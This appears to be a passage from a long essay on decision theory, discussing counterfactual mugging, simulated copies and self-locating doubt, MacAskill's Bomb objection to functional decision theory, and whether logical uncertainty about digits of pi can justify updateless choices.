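### Counting the same $100 twice

Getting the credences right isn't enough if you then miscalculate what each copy can do. A forum commenter raised a case in which Omega asks for $101 on tails and gives you only $100 on heads. Paying loses 50 cents on average, so you should refuse. But suppose that on heads Omega runs two simulations of you. Of the three people who might hear "tails", two are simulated, so you have a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation. Paying now seems to be worth

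2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

If you played this game many times and always paid, you would steadily lose money.

The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole $100, when Omega hands it over only once. A defender of the simulation argument accepted this and answered that it takes two simulated payments to get one reward. For example, if Omega picks one of its simulations at random and acts on that one's answer, each simulation has only half a chance of mattering. The value of paying is then

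2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33

and you refuse, as you should.

How much a simulation can influence depends on how Omega combines the two answers. In other versions, it also depends on what you expect the other simulation to do:

| Omega gives the $100 if | Value of paying if you expect to pay | Value of paying if you expect to refuse | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a randomly chosen simulation pays | −$0.33 | −$0.33 | Always refuse |
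| both simulations pay | $33.00 | −$33.67 | Always refuse |
| at least one simulation pays | −$33.67 | $33.00 | Pay 49.5% of the time |

In the last case, paying about half the time is worth $12.25 on average, because Omega has two chances to see you pay and only one chance to charge you. A causal reasoner who expects to pay 49.5% of the time finds paying and refusing equally good, so CDT permits this policy.

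The second case is more worrying. If you expect to pay, each simulation really can lose you the $100 by refusing, so you aren't miscounting when you conclude that paying is worth $33. CDT permits you to keep paying, and you keep losing 50 cents. It also permits you to refuse, but gives you no way to move from the worse policy to the better one.

### Dorothea and her twin

Many predictions don't come from exact copies, and Cooper and colleagues ask whether a similar doubt can still support the best policy. They use a dependence function, F, which maps your policy to the policy of whatever part of the world depends on you. If you one-box with probability *p*, an exact copy does the same, so F(*p*) = *p*. A predictor that is right 75% of the time fills the box with probability F(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*.

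Their main example is more complicated. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each can keep quiet or testify against the other. Theodora has to choose twice, because she takes a drug that makes her forget the first time. She counts as keeping quiet only if she does so both times. What Dorothea gets, in units of utility, is:

| | Theodora keeps quiet both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
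|---|---|---|
| Dorothea keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Testifying is better for Dorothea by 2 whatever Theodora does, but the twins think alike. If Dorothea keeps quiet with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to keep quiet each time with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

There is a simple way to produce this, though it looks arbitrary. Each time Theodora wakes, she runs three simulations of Dorothea. She then does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two wakings she runs six simulations, so there are seven Dorotheas including the real one. Under thirding, Dorothea therefore has a credence of only 1/7 in being the real one.

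If she is herself, keeping quiet costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). By keeping quiet, she then raises Theodora's chance of keeping quiet at that waking by 2/3. This helps only if Theodora also keeps quiet at the other waking, and is then worth 3 to the real Dorothea. The expected gain from keeping quiet is therefore

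6/7 × 3 × 2/3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × F(*p*) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when *p* is about 0.88, which is the ex ante optimal policy, with an expected utility of about 2.19. But it is also zero when *p* is about 0.36, the worst policy, with an expected utility of only 1.68. CDT even permits Dorothea to always testify, because if every simulation testifies, no single one can change the majority.

### How smooth the dependence has to be

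Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can exactly replace a dependence only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of your various acts, with no negative coefficients. Dorothea's function qualifies once you write the probability of testifying as 1 − *p*, but F(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) doesn't. A predictor with this second function always fills the box if you decide by tossing a fair coin, and never fills it if you are certain of your choice. However many times it simulated a coin-tosser, the simulations might all choose alike, and it would then have to leave the box empty, as it would for someone certain to make that choice.

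If F is continuous, meaning it never jumps, you can approximate it as closely as you like by adding simulations, and the best policies in the approximations approach the best policies in the real problem. If F is also differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, you only need simulations that match it near the policy you expect to follow. Under CDT, you only consider whether to depart from that policy now, so F's values elsewhere don't matter.

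For differentiable functions, Cooper and colleagues also give a method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, that doesn't mention simulations. It gives more weight to things that respond more strongly to your policy. They apply it to a version of the twins' problem where Dorothea takes a medicine that sometimes makes her choose at random. Her credence in being herself is 1/6 with one permissible set of weights, and 1/3 if she instead imagines one simulation for each of the three choices in the story, but she should keep quiet in both cases.

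Oddly, Dorothea can choose between these numbers. In the original version, she could also imagine that Theodora runs a fourth simulation at each waking and ignores the result. This would lower her credence in being herself from 1/7 to 1/9 without changing what she should do. If Theodora really runs simulations, there is presumably a fact about how many, and Dorothea should use that number. If Theodora is just a woman who thinks like her sister, the credences seem to be weights that make the calculation work, and it is hard to see what Dorothea is supposed to doubt.

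The method fails altogether for some functions that jump. In one of their cases, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow this policy, drinking looks better as long as you give any credence to being real. If you are real, the wine is safe and you would enjoy it. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink the wine even if the predictor poisons it.

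Cooper and colleagues prove that no acceptable rule for self-locating belief avoids this. They require only that the rule give some credence to your being an exact copy of yourself, if one might exist, and none to your being in a situation that can't arise. An updateless agent avoids the problem and leaves the wine alone.

The doubting agent also needs to be able to randomize independently of its simulation. Suppose you can buy one of two boxes for $1, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation of you didn't buy. If the simulation bought neither, the predictor chose a box at random. When you and the simulation always do the same thing, buying a box always loses you $1, so you should buy neither. But if you expect to buy neither, each box seems worth $1.50 and costs only $1. Doubting that you are real doesn't help, because if you are the simulation, you expect the real you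 to buy neither box.

### When copies can't coordinate

Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) points out that, in general, passing CDT's test with thirding (also called the self-indication assumption, or SIA) is necessary for a policy to be the best one, but not sufficient. Wei Dai gives a simple case in which a bad policy passes. The absent-minded driver now gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both, so he should keep driving. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he is certain that he is at the first. If he continues, he will leave at the second exit and get nothing, so he leaves now and gets 1.

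An updateless driver compares whole policies and gets 2. An evidential driver who uses halfing also gets 2, because he takes his choice at this exit as evidence of what he does at the other. Wei Dai concludes that causal reasoning with thirding can't reliably coordinate even copies that see the same thing. Evidential reasoning with halfing can coordinate those copies, but not copies that see different things. An updateless agent can coordinate both kinds, although it sometimes has to choose a whole policy in advance, as in McAllister's version.

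Copies that see different things are a particular problem for an agent that relies on doubt. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. If your shoes are red and you consider only people who see red shoes when asking who you might be, you can't suspect that you are your twin, so you will testify. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow you to give some credence to being someone whose surroundings look different from yours. Taken literally, this means suspecting that you are the twin in blue shoes while you look at your red ones. An updateless agent only has to know that the twins' choices are correlated.

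### Doubting your reality or caring about unreal worlds

To pay Omega because you doubt that you are real, you have to believe that the person hearing "tails" could be a simulation and that Omega acts on that simulation's choice. Suppose Omega predicts you without simulating anyone, but your friend Bill has promised to simulate you hearing "tails" if the coin lands heads. You should then have a credence of 0.5 in being Bill's simulation, but paying Bill's imitation of Omega has no effect on the real one, so a causal reasoner refuses. An evidential reasoner with the same doubt pays, because if the coin did land heads, paying is a sign that Omega predicted it and gave you the money. It is strange that Bill, who has no money and no influence over Omega, could give you a reason to pay.

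An updateless agent doesn't care what Bill does. But when it pays, it gives up $100 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, even though it may be certain that this world isn't the actual one. In the comments on Fallenstein's *SUDT*, which sets out a simple formal version of updateless decision theory, one reader described someone who doesn't care about worlds they don't live in. This person will refuse to pay Omega even if they follow the theory. Fallenstein accepted this, saying that a decision theory shouldn't tell people what to value.

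The exchange suggests that updating can also be described as no longer caring about any world where you aren't having your present experience, since both lead to the same choice in counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein gave two reasons to keep caring about those worlds. He imagined being an l-zombie, a possible person whom nobody runs, and found that if his choice affected the real world, he would still care what happened there. He also noted that your choice sometimes determines whether you exist as a conscious person. You then have to decide how good it would be if you didn't exist, a question that ordinary updating never raises.

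Another argument for caring about the outcome that didn't happen uses a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead every time, while someone who ignores the other outcome gets nothing. This is a good reason to want to be the kind of person who pays, but a weaker reason to pay once you know how the coin landed. Your reward depends on what you would have done had it landed the other way, and you could still keep the $100.

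Wei Dai has doubts about the updateless answer too, because it seems incompatible with ordinary selfishness. If someone copies you, each of you will probably care more about yourself than about the other, whereas copies of an updateless agent would care about both equally. Wei Dai therefore considers an agent that cares about the other world, but less than about its own. If it values a dollar there at *w* times a dollar here, it should pay when *w* × $10,000 exceeds $100, so *w* only has to be above 0.01. If the reward were $101, *w* would have to be above about 0.99, so a slight preference for its own world could make it refuse.

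An agent that doubts its own reality still needs this sort of concern. As in Newcomb's problem, a simulation has to care about the real person who gets the money. If it values that person's dollars at *w* times its own, the same thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 apply. The difference is that this person lives in the same world as the simulation, and the doubting agent never has to make a sacrifice for someone it is certain doesn't exist.

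## Should an agent disbelieve what it plainly sees?

In counterfactual mugging, you have only Omega's word for how the coin landed, so it is fairly easy to doubt. It is harder to doubt something you can see for yourself.

### A million dollars in plain view

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor still puts a million dollars in the right-hand box only if it expects you to take that box alone, but now you can see whether the money is there. Whether it is or not, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the right-hand one. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both, because you already know what the boxes contain, so your choice gives you no further evidence about that. Yet people who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find the million, while those who would take both boxes usually find the right-hand one empty.

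We can't say what the doubt does here until we know what the predictor imagines. Suppose it simulates you looking at a full box, fills the real box if the simulation takes only that one, and never makes a mistake. You now see a full box. If you expect to take one box, the simulation and the real you both see a million, so your credence in being simulated is 0.5. As the simulation, you would get the real you $1,000,000 by taking one box, instead of the $1,000 they would pick up on finding the other box empty. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is

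0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000

If you expect to take both boxes, the real you will find an empty box, and only the simulation will see a full one. So if you see a million dollars, you can infer that you are the simulation and the money isn't real. You should still take one box, because your choice as the simulation would put a million dollars in front of the real you.

Under these assumptions, an empty box proves that you are real, since the predictor never imagined you looking at one, so you may as well take the $1,000. But a different predictor might test how you respond to an empty box, and fill the real one only if you would leave the $1,000 even then. By a similar calculation, you should then leave the $1,000 and take only the empty box. According to *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, which considers this kind of predictor, you can never know for sure that the box is empty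 if the predictor has a reason to ask what you would do on seeing it empty.

### A bomb in the left box

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and left both boxes empty if she predicted you would take Left. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so you have no reputation to protect.

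MacAskill is criticizing functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed and which is closely related to updateless decision theory. Under both theories, you should choose for the predictor's simulation as well as for yourself, and functional decision theory recommends Left.

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person sees, and Wei Dai points out in the comments on the essay that this matters. If the simulation sees no bomb, it will take Left, so you would see a real bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake. You should then take Right, and an updateless agent agrees. The two sides disagree only if the simulation sees a bomb too. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) therefore rewrites the case so that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. Stuart Armstrong adds a reason to read it this way in *Pragmatic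 FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026). If the predictor wrote her note before working out what you would do, you couldn't learn anything about the bomb from it. For the note to be informative, she has to consider how you would respond to reading it.

Let us assume that the simulation sees the bomb and the note and ends painlessly as soon as it has chosen. We also assume that the predictor's rare mistakes happen afterwards, when it places the bomb.

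Left is easily the better policy when judged in advance. If you would take Right on seeing a bomb, you will almost certainly lose $100, whereas if you would take Left, you will almost certainly find no bomb and lose nothing. Taking Left does carry a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, but even if you would pay a trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning, the expected cost of that risk is $1.

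One commenter thought the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgement. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had the same tiny chance of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes the case less gruesome, but you would still be paying $1,000 when you could see that the other box cost $100.

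### Who is looking at the bomb?

Suppose you see the bomb and would take Left. The simulation always sees a bomb, but the real you sees one only if the predictor makes a mistake. Under thirding, your credence in being real should be about one in a trillion trillion, and under halfing it should be half that. If you would take Right, the real you almost always sees a bomb too, so your credence in being real is about 0.5.

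The argument that you can safely take Left because you are almost certainly not in the room with the bomb assumes that you were going to take Left. The table shows what the real you loses in each case, ignoring the predictor's errors.

| | You are real | You are simulated, and the real you would take Left on seeing a bomb | You are simulated, and the real you would take Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
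| You take Left | Your life | Nothing | Nothing |
| You take Right | $100 | Your life | $100 |

Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. If you expect to take Right, you have an even chance of being real. Switching to Left would save $100 if you are simulated and cost you an extra $9,999,900 if you are real, an expected loss of about $5 million. So a causal reasoner who expects to take Right will take Right. If you expect to take Left, you are almost certainly the simulation. Switching to Right would then put a bomb in front of a real person who is going to take Left, so you take Left.

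CDT permits both policies, even for an agent that takes the doubt fully seriously. With transparent boxes, the doubting agent took one box whatever it expected to do, because it risked only $1,000 for the sake of a million. Here it would risk its life for $100, and an even chance of being simulated isn't nearly enough to justify that. EDT, by contrast, favours Left once the agent doubts that it is real, because taking Left is strong evidence that it is the simulation.

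These calculations also assume that you are certain about the predictor. Another commenter thought it more probable that you had been misinformed about her. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the story is false and somebody has just put a bomb in the box. Left is then the better policy only if you would pay less than about $100 million to avoid burning, down from about $10<sup>26</sup>. Anyone actually in this room should probably take Right for this reason alone. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts that you should wonder whether you had gone mad, but treats the agent's beliefs as fixed by the problem. That is fair in a thought experiment, but awkward for a defender of Left who wants to fix the belief about the predictor and leave the belief about the bomb open.

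### The case for trusting your eyes

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain of your situation and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. You don't need a theory of expected utility to compare losing $100 with burning to death. Functional decision theory violates this principle, and MacAskill finds its implications in Bomb much less plausible than even the worst implications of CDT or EDT.

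He doesn't deny that being the sort of person who would take Left can benefit you. But he thinks we can evaluate people's characters and acts separately, so the best character to have may sometimes lead you to do the wrong thing.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a case where giving in costs only $1. Someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay. They are very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Functional decision theory can tell you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz replies, "How is that even relevant? You are being blackmailed." He thinks it would be insane not to pay, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

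Defenders often say that their agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that with transparent boxes, people who would leave the $1,000 behind do better on average, because they are more likely to find a million. But of two people looking at the same boxes, the one who takes both always does better. Schwarz prefers a test that compares agents across many decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them.

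In *Functional Decision Theory* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which you would have to doubt much more than one odd room. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether you would cut off your own leg for no benefit thirty years after waking, and it wakes you only if it predicts that you would. Thirty years later, you are awake and have a saw. If the simulation is conscious and you would never cut off your leg, the calculation from Bomb gives you a credence of about 99.9% that you are simulated. You would have to conclude that your thirty years of seemingly ordinary life were almost certainly part of the predictor's simulation.

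### Judging the policy or the act

One defence of taking Left accepts that the bomb is real. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. Whatever procedure leads people into Bomb, those who would take Left nearly always escape without paying. Demski thinks that objecting to the rare one who burns is like calling a good bet irrational because it lost. Armstrong writes that "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data only if the company is likely to pay a ransom. A company that never pays will sometimes lose its data because the criminal misjudged it.

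The comparison with a bet leaves out what makes Bomb difficult, which is that you can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back. To explain why you shouldn't take Right, a defender needs something that binds you now. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests loyalty to your past self, and imagines someone who committed long ago to doing whatever would have been best to commit to. On seeing the bomb, this person weeps, paces about for an hour and takes Left, without ever suspecting that the bomb might not be there. This makes the choice easier to understand, but a defender who relies on it seems to concede that taking Left is bad for you.

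### Two readings of the same problem

The other line of defence denies that you know you are in the room. In the forum discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a commenter called dxu points out that a problem can describe someone receiving a threat without saying whether that person is real or imagined by the blackmailer. Your choice then largely determines which you are. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, but if you refuse, you are probably hypothetical, and your refusal protects the real you from ever receiving the threat.

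Schwarz wasn't persuaded and answered, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself". He was also sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Some forum readers agreed. One said that "you" in a problem normally means a real person, and another appealed to the cogito.

Nesov thinks the two sides are talking past each other because they interpret the problem differently. Most people assume the scene in a thought experiment is really happening. People used to updateless decision theory take the description only as a list of observations, and ask what you would do if you made them. If someone asks what you would do if the sky turned green, the hypothetical you sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that the sky is green. On this reading, if you would take Left, the scene in Bomb is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination.

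A simple program shows that this reading makes sense. In a repeated game where each player cooperates or defects, the program cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Suppose you give it a record of a hundred rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. The record must be fake, because the program would never have played that way. The program still has a definite response, which is to cooperate, and you can learn something by finding out what it is. If the program could reflect on its own rules, it could also work out that somebody was deceiving it.

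If the predictor were perfect, someone who would take Left could likewise infer that the bomb wasn't real. But MacAskill's predictor sometimes makes mistakes, so the scene he describes could really happen even to this person, and MacAskill is entitled to ask what they should do if it does.

*FDT only applies to embedded agents* (2026) argues that a decision problem can't stipulate that you know you aren't in a simulation, because an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and would have to stand outside that world to know this. That seems too strong. You can know that a particular predictor had no means of creating a conscious copy of you without seeing the universe from outside. MacAskill's predictor did run a simulation, but Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious. If you know this and know that you are conscious, you know that you are real.

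Doubting that you are real therefore answers MacAskill's objection only in some versions of Bomb. If a conscious simulation of you sees the same bomb, you aren't certain which situation you are in, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. Appealing to the simulation doesn't change the example, because the simulation was part of it from the start. But this defense gives up the claim that you should knowingly burn, since a doubting agent takes Left only because it thinks nobody will burn. If the simulation isn't conscious, you have no such reason to doubt that you are real, and a defender who still recommends Left has to rely on the policy argument. Armstrong made much the same distinction in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He would take Left if the predictor simulated him reading the note, and Right if he knew that she hadn't.

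Even then, trusting your eyes will cost you $100. The unconscious simulation, like the zombie in Newcomb's problem, will choose just as you do, so you will find a bomb in Left and have to pay to avoid it. With transparent boxes, the same reasoning would cost you almost a million dollars, which may be why people find it easier to accept the defenders' advice there.

### Burning to save someone else $100

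If you are the simulation, you also need a reason to care what happens to the real you. As in Newcomb's problem, someone who wouldn't care can ignore the possibility that they are simulated. Wei Dai pointed out that this person should take Right, because Left will kill them if they are real. One reader replied that this person would have committed to Left if asked before opening their eyes. Wei Dai answered that they could accept this and still say they had never made that commitment.

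In the original Newcomb's problem, the simulation needed only a very slight concern for the real participant to take one box, because it gave up nothing by doing so. The same is true of taking the bomb in Bomb, as long as the simulation ends before the explosion. But the simulation might continue long enough for the simulated person to feel the fire. In the comments on *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva says that ghosts would take the bomb even if they expected the predictor to simulate a painful death, because they care so much more about what happens to their real selves. eva admits to not knowing how they would reach that view. An argument that only real things matter would have to convince a ghost who feels sure of being real and expects to die painfully.

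Even if you cared about the real you exactly as much as about yourself, you wouldn't burn to death to save them $100, because you wouldn't do it to save yourself $100. Left also stops being the better policy when judged in advance, because a conscious being now almost certainly burns, where before the chance was only one in a trillion trillion. If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, Left is worthwhile only if the simulated person's agony counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of a real person's. It is hard to see why being simulated would make the same pain matter so much less.

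## Does the doubt reach arithmetic and logic?

Someone who doubts that the bomb in front of them is real still trusts their own arithmetic when they multiply probabilities by losses and act on the result. But a predictor that can suppose there is a bomb might also suppose that a false sum is correct, so even a calculation the person has just done could be part of the predictor's hypothetical.

### A digit in place of the coin

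To study this possibility, Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is even and asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid on learning it was even.

Before you work out the digit, you are uncertain about something that logic alone settles, which is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the idea with the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. You have no more reason to expect an even digit than an odd one, so a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin.

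Unlike the coin, though, the digit is something you can check yourself. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega imagines telling you that it is even, and lets the imagined you calculate freely. If you get an odd digit, Omega's statement is false, so you must be the imagined one and should pay. If you get an even digit, you are real and can keep your money. This policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 better than always paying, because you never pay with real money. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an ideal reasoner that does the same.

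Omega can prevent this by falsifying the calculation as well. If Omega plays the game with the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, it has to find out what you would do if the digit were even. In Nesov's version, it takes a copy of your program, finds the step that checks whether the digit is odd, and sets the answer to "no". The hypothetical you then finishes the calculation, believes the digit is even, and pays or refuses.

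So if you have just calculated a digit and found it to be even, you might be the version whose calculation Omega altered. Wei Dai suggested treating this as uncertainty about your own program. You would get "even" whether the digit was even or Omega had altered your calculation, so you should act as if you didn't know whether the digit is even. Your credence that it is even then stays at 0.5, and paying still gains $4,950 on average.

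### Supposing the impossible

Descartes already doubted arithmetic when he supposed that a deceiver could make him go wrong in adding two and three. This doubt is more radical than doubt about the senses. When the interviewer imagines a guard looking up at a dark camera light, she imagines something that could have happened. But the 10,001st digit of pi could not have been even, so if Omega supposes that it is, no possible world contains the supposed situation.

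This weakens one of the usual reasons for paying. Some people pay Omega in the coin version because they think every possible world exists, including the one where the coin landed heads. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai says it seems to make no sense to think that impossible worlds exist too, and adds that the early versions of updateless decision theory do update on mathematical facts.

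However, someone could wrongly calculate that the digit is even, since people often make mistakes in long calculations. You can therefore doubt your own result without thinking that pi might have been a different number. You only have to think that the digit may be odd and that something has interfered with your calculation, much as something could interfere with your eyes.

The predictor has a harder job because, as *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out, Omega has to evaluate what you would do if a digit of pi were different. If Omega only tells you that the digit is even, it can run your program on that message and see what the program does. If you verify the digit yourself, it is unclear what Omega should run. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concludes that the problem is then undefined. Omega could ask what you would do if your method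 of checking malfunctioned, but it can malfunction in many ways, and you might pay in some and refuse in others.

### A calculator that shows the other answer

In another of Nesov's examples, the calculation happens outside your head. You are taking a test and must answer whether Q is even, where Q is a formula too complicated for you to work out. You have an old calculator that makes random errors and is right 99% of the time. It shows "even", so you write that down. Omega then asks you to consider the case where the same calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, showed "odd". You have to tell Omega what to write on the test sheet in that case.

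The obvious answer is "even". Q is the same number in both cases, and you are 99% sure it is even, so the calculator in the other case probably made one of its rare errors.

To see what is wrong with this, assume that Omega follows a fixed rule. Whenever the calculator shows "odd", it writes whatever you would have told it if the calculator had shown "even". Out of 100 runs of the test, the number of correct sheets is:

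| | If Q is even | If Q is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tell Omega to write "even" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| You tell Omega to write "odd" | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If you judge the choice in advance, you should tell Omega to write "odd", even though you remain 99% sure that Q is even. If Q is even, 99 versions of you see "even" and together decide what goes on a single sheet. If Q is odd, only one version sees "even", but it decides 99 sheets. You are probably one of the 99, but then your share of the decision is only 1/99 of a sheet. Saying "even" therefore gains 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01 sheets on average, while saying "odd" gains 0.01 × 99 = 0.99.

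Several readers correctly objected that the answer depends on how Omega chose the other case. If Omega takes your situation and changes only the display, the "odd" has nothing to do with Q, and you should tell Omega to write "even".

According to a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, if a box is full in some possible worlds and empty in others, opening it mostly tells you which kind of world you are in. When you work out a mathematical fact, you also learn what every working calculator in every world would show. The old calculator's display can be either kind of evidence. It is good evidence about Q when the answer doesn't depend on supposing that the display was different. But under Omega's rule, your answer only counts in runs where the calculator showed "odd", so you have to treat your own "even" as the result of one run.

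Nesov thinks the same is true of proofs. Suppose you prove that Q is even by a method that goes wrong once in a trillion times, while in the other case you have only a calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Nesov says that, on the updateless view, you should still go with the calculator in that other case. This also depends on Omega's rule. Going with the calculator is correct if Omega always uses what you would say after proving that Q is even, including when Q is odd and such a proof would be an extremely unlikely error. If Omega instead uses whatever you would actually prove about Q, you should trust the proof, since it would almost always give you the right answer.

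### How far one false digit spreads

You can easily suppose that an old calculator displayed a different result, because little else depends on the display. A result you work out in your head is connected to much more. One of Nesov's readers asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying in the usual way, you get 30 + 8 = 38, but if you add 13 + 13 + 13, you get 39. To stop you noticing, a predictor that supposes the false product would also have to falsify your addition, and then whatever you might use to check it.

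*Doubts about Updatelessness* makes this argument about pi, using an agent that reasons with a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient betting program, called a trader, can make unlimited profits from it. The traders include every pattern of betting that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. Some calculate digits of pi by well-known methods and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some work in encrypted form, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own working and report an error if anyone changes it. Omega has to deceive all of these traders about the digit, then falsify whatever is connected to their calculations, and so on until it has falsified all of mathematics.

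Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations, but then it rewards agents for how they think. Suppose two inductors are playing for a digit that is really 1, and Omega has to find out what each would do if the digit were 0. The first relies on traders whose methods are too obscure for Omega to find, so even in Omega's supposition it knows that the digit is 1. It realises that the situation isn't real, and pays. The second relies on ordinary methods, which Omega alters, so it believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega rewards only the first, because of a detail of its workings unrelated to how willing it is to pay.

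*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair and that suppositions of this kind don't really exist. It compares them to simulating what you would do if you were convinced the moon was about to crash into the Earth. You probably can't control what that version of you does, and nobody should expect you to.

The argument shows that "what would you do if this digit were even?" has no single correct answer, but it doesn't rule out that you are the result of somebody's attempt to answer it. A predictor can run a crudely altered version of you and act on what it does. If that version is conscious, it may check its own calculations with the same confidence as you. You would want to know which of your calculations the predictor hasn't altered.

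You can safely use those calculations. In an example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Omega asks you for $1 if a bit is 0. If the bit is 1, Omega gives you $2, provided you would have paid had it been 0. Before deciding, you may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Always being willing to pay earns you 50 cents on average, while being willing to pay only when the second bit is 1 earns you 62.5 cents. This works only if Omega keeps the second bit unchanged when it considers what you would have done had the first bit been different. An agent should therefore learn everything it can about whatever the predictor holds fixed, and choose a policy only for the rest.

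Someone in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* proposed a way for Omega to avoid altering any calculations. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, then "if it is even, you pay" and "if it is even, you refuse" are both true in ordinary logic, since anything follows from a falsehood. Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. Working out the digit takes a lot of calculation, but it may be easy to prove from your program that you pay whenever you believe the digit is even. The objection was that some digits might have very short proofs, so you might be unable to arrange a shorter one about yourself, and it seems wrong to penalise you for that.

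### Two and two

One way to avoid impossible worlds is to treat a calculation as just another experience. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, the essayist considers a version of the game that uses the twentieth digit of pi. Nobody takes in the whole calculation in a single moment, so by the time Omega asks for the money, you may be a hypothetical who falsely thinks the digit is even, while in reality it is odd and your payment earns a reward. On this view, you can doubt a step in a proof for the same reasons you can doubt a memory of being hired.

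This is convincing for long calculations. To work out the 10,000th digit of pi, you have to rely on a computer or on pages of notes you can't check all at once.

The view is much less convincing for short calculations. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because 2 + 2 is 4, and says that it would have given you $10,000 if 2 + 2 had been 5. The essayist concedes that the view might fail for a mind that can hold the whole calculation at once, but adds that you would still make your decision at a different moment from the calculation. That hardly helps here, because you can add two and two again while deciding whether to pay.

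You could still wonder whether 2 + 2 only seems to be 4 because Omega has altered your mind, but you have a reason to pay only if you also have some credence that 2 + 2 is really 5. If it is, subtracting 4 from both sides gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by 100 then makes $100 equal to nothing, so paying Omega is free, and multiplying by 10,000 makes the prize worth nothing too. You can no longer work out whether paying is a good idea. A false digit of pi also leads to contradictions, but they take so many steps to derive that you can finish your calculation without reaching one.

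One of Nesov's readers thought that even the answer to 2 + 2 is only a reading from an imperfect calculator, the brain. Nesov partly agreed, but replied that you still need a particular way of reasoning to think about how your methods might fail. You can doubt any result you choose to examine, but while doing so you rely on other results that you aren't examining.

An updateless agent has a simpler reason to refuse, as another commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* noticed. Nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on something like whether 1 equals 1, because they would already have known the answer. But if you were programming an agent and didn't know the millionth digit of pi, you would want the agent to pay even after seeing a proof that the digit is even. The agent might, however, think so fast that the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 is to you. It would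 then have no more reason than you do to doubt its arithmetic, and if it paid, it would be following a policy that made sense only because its programmer didn't know the digit.

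## Does the doubt destroy all evidence, including the evidence for itself?

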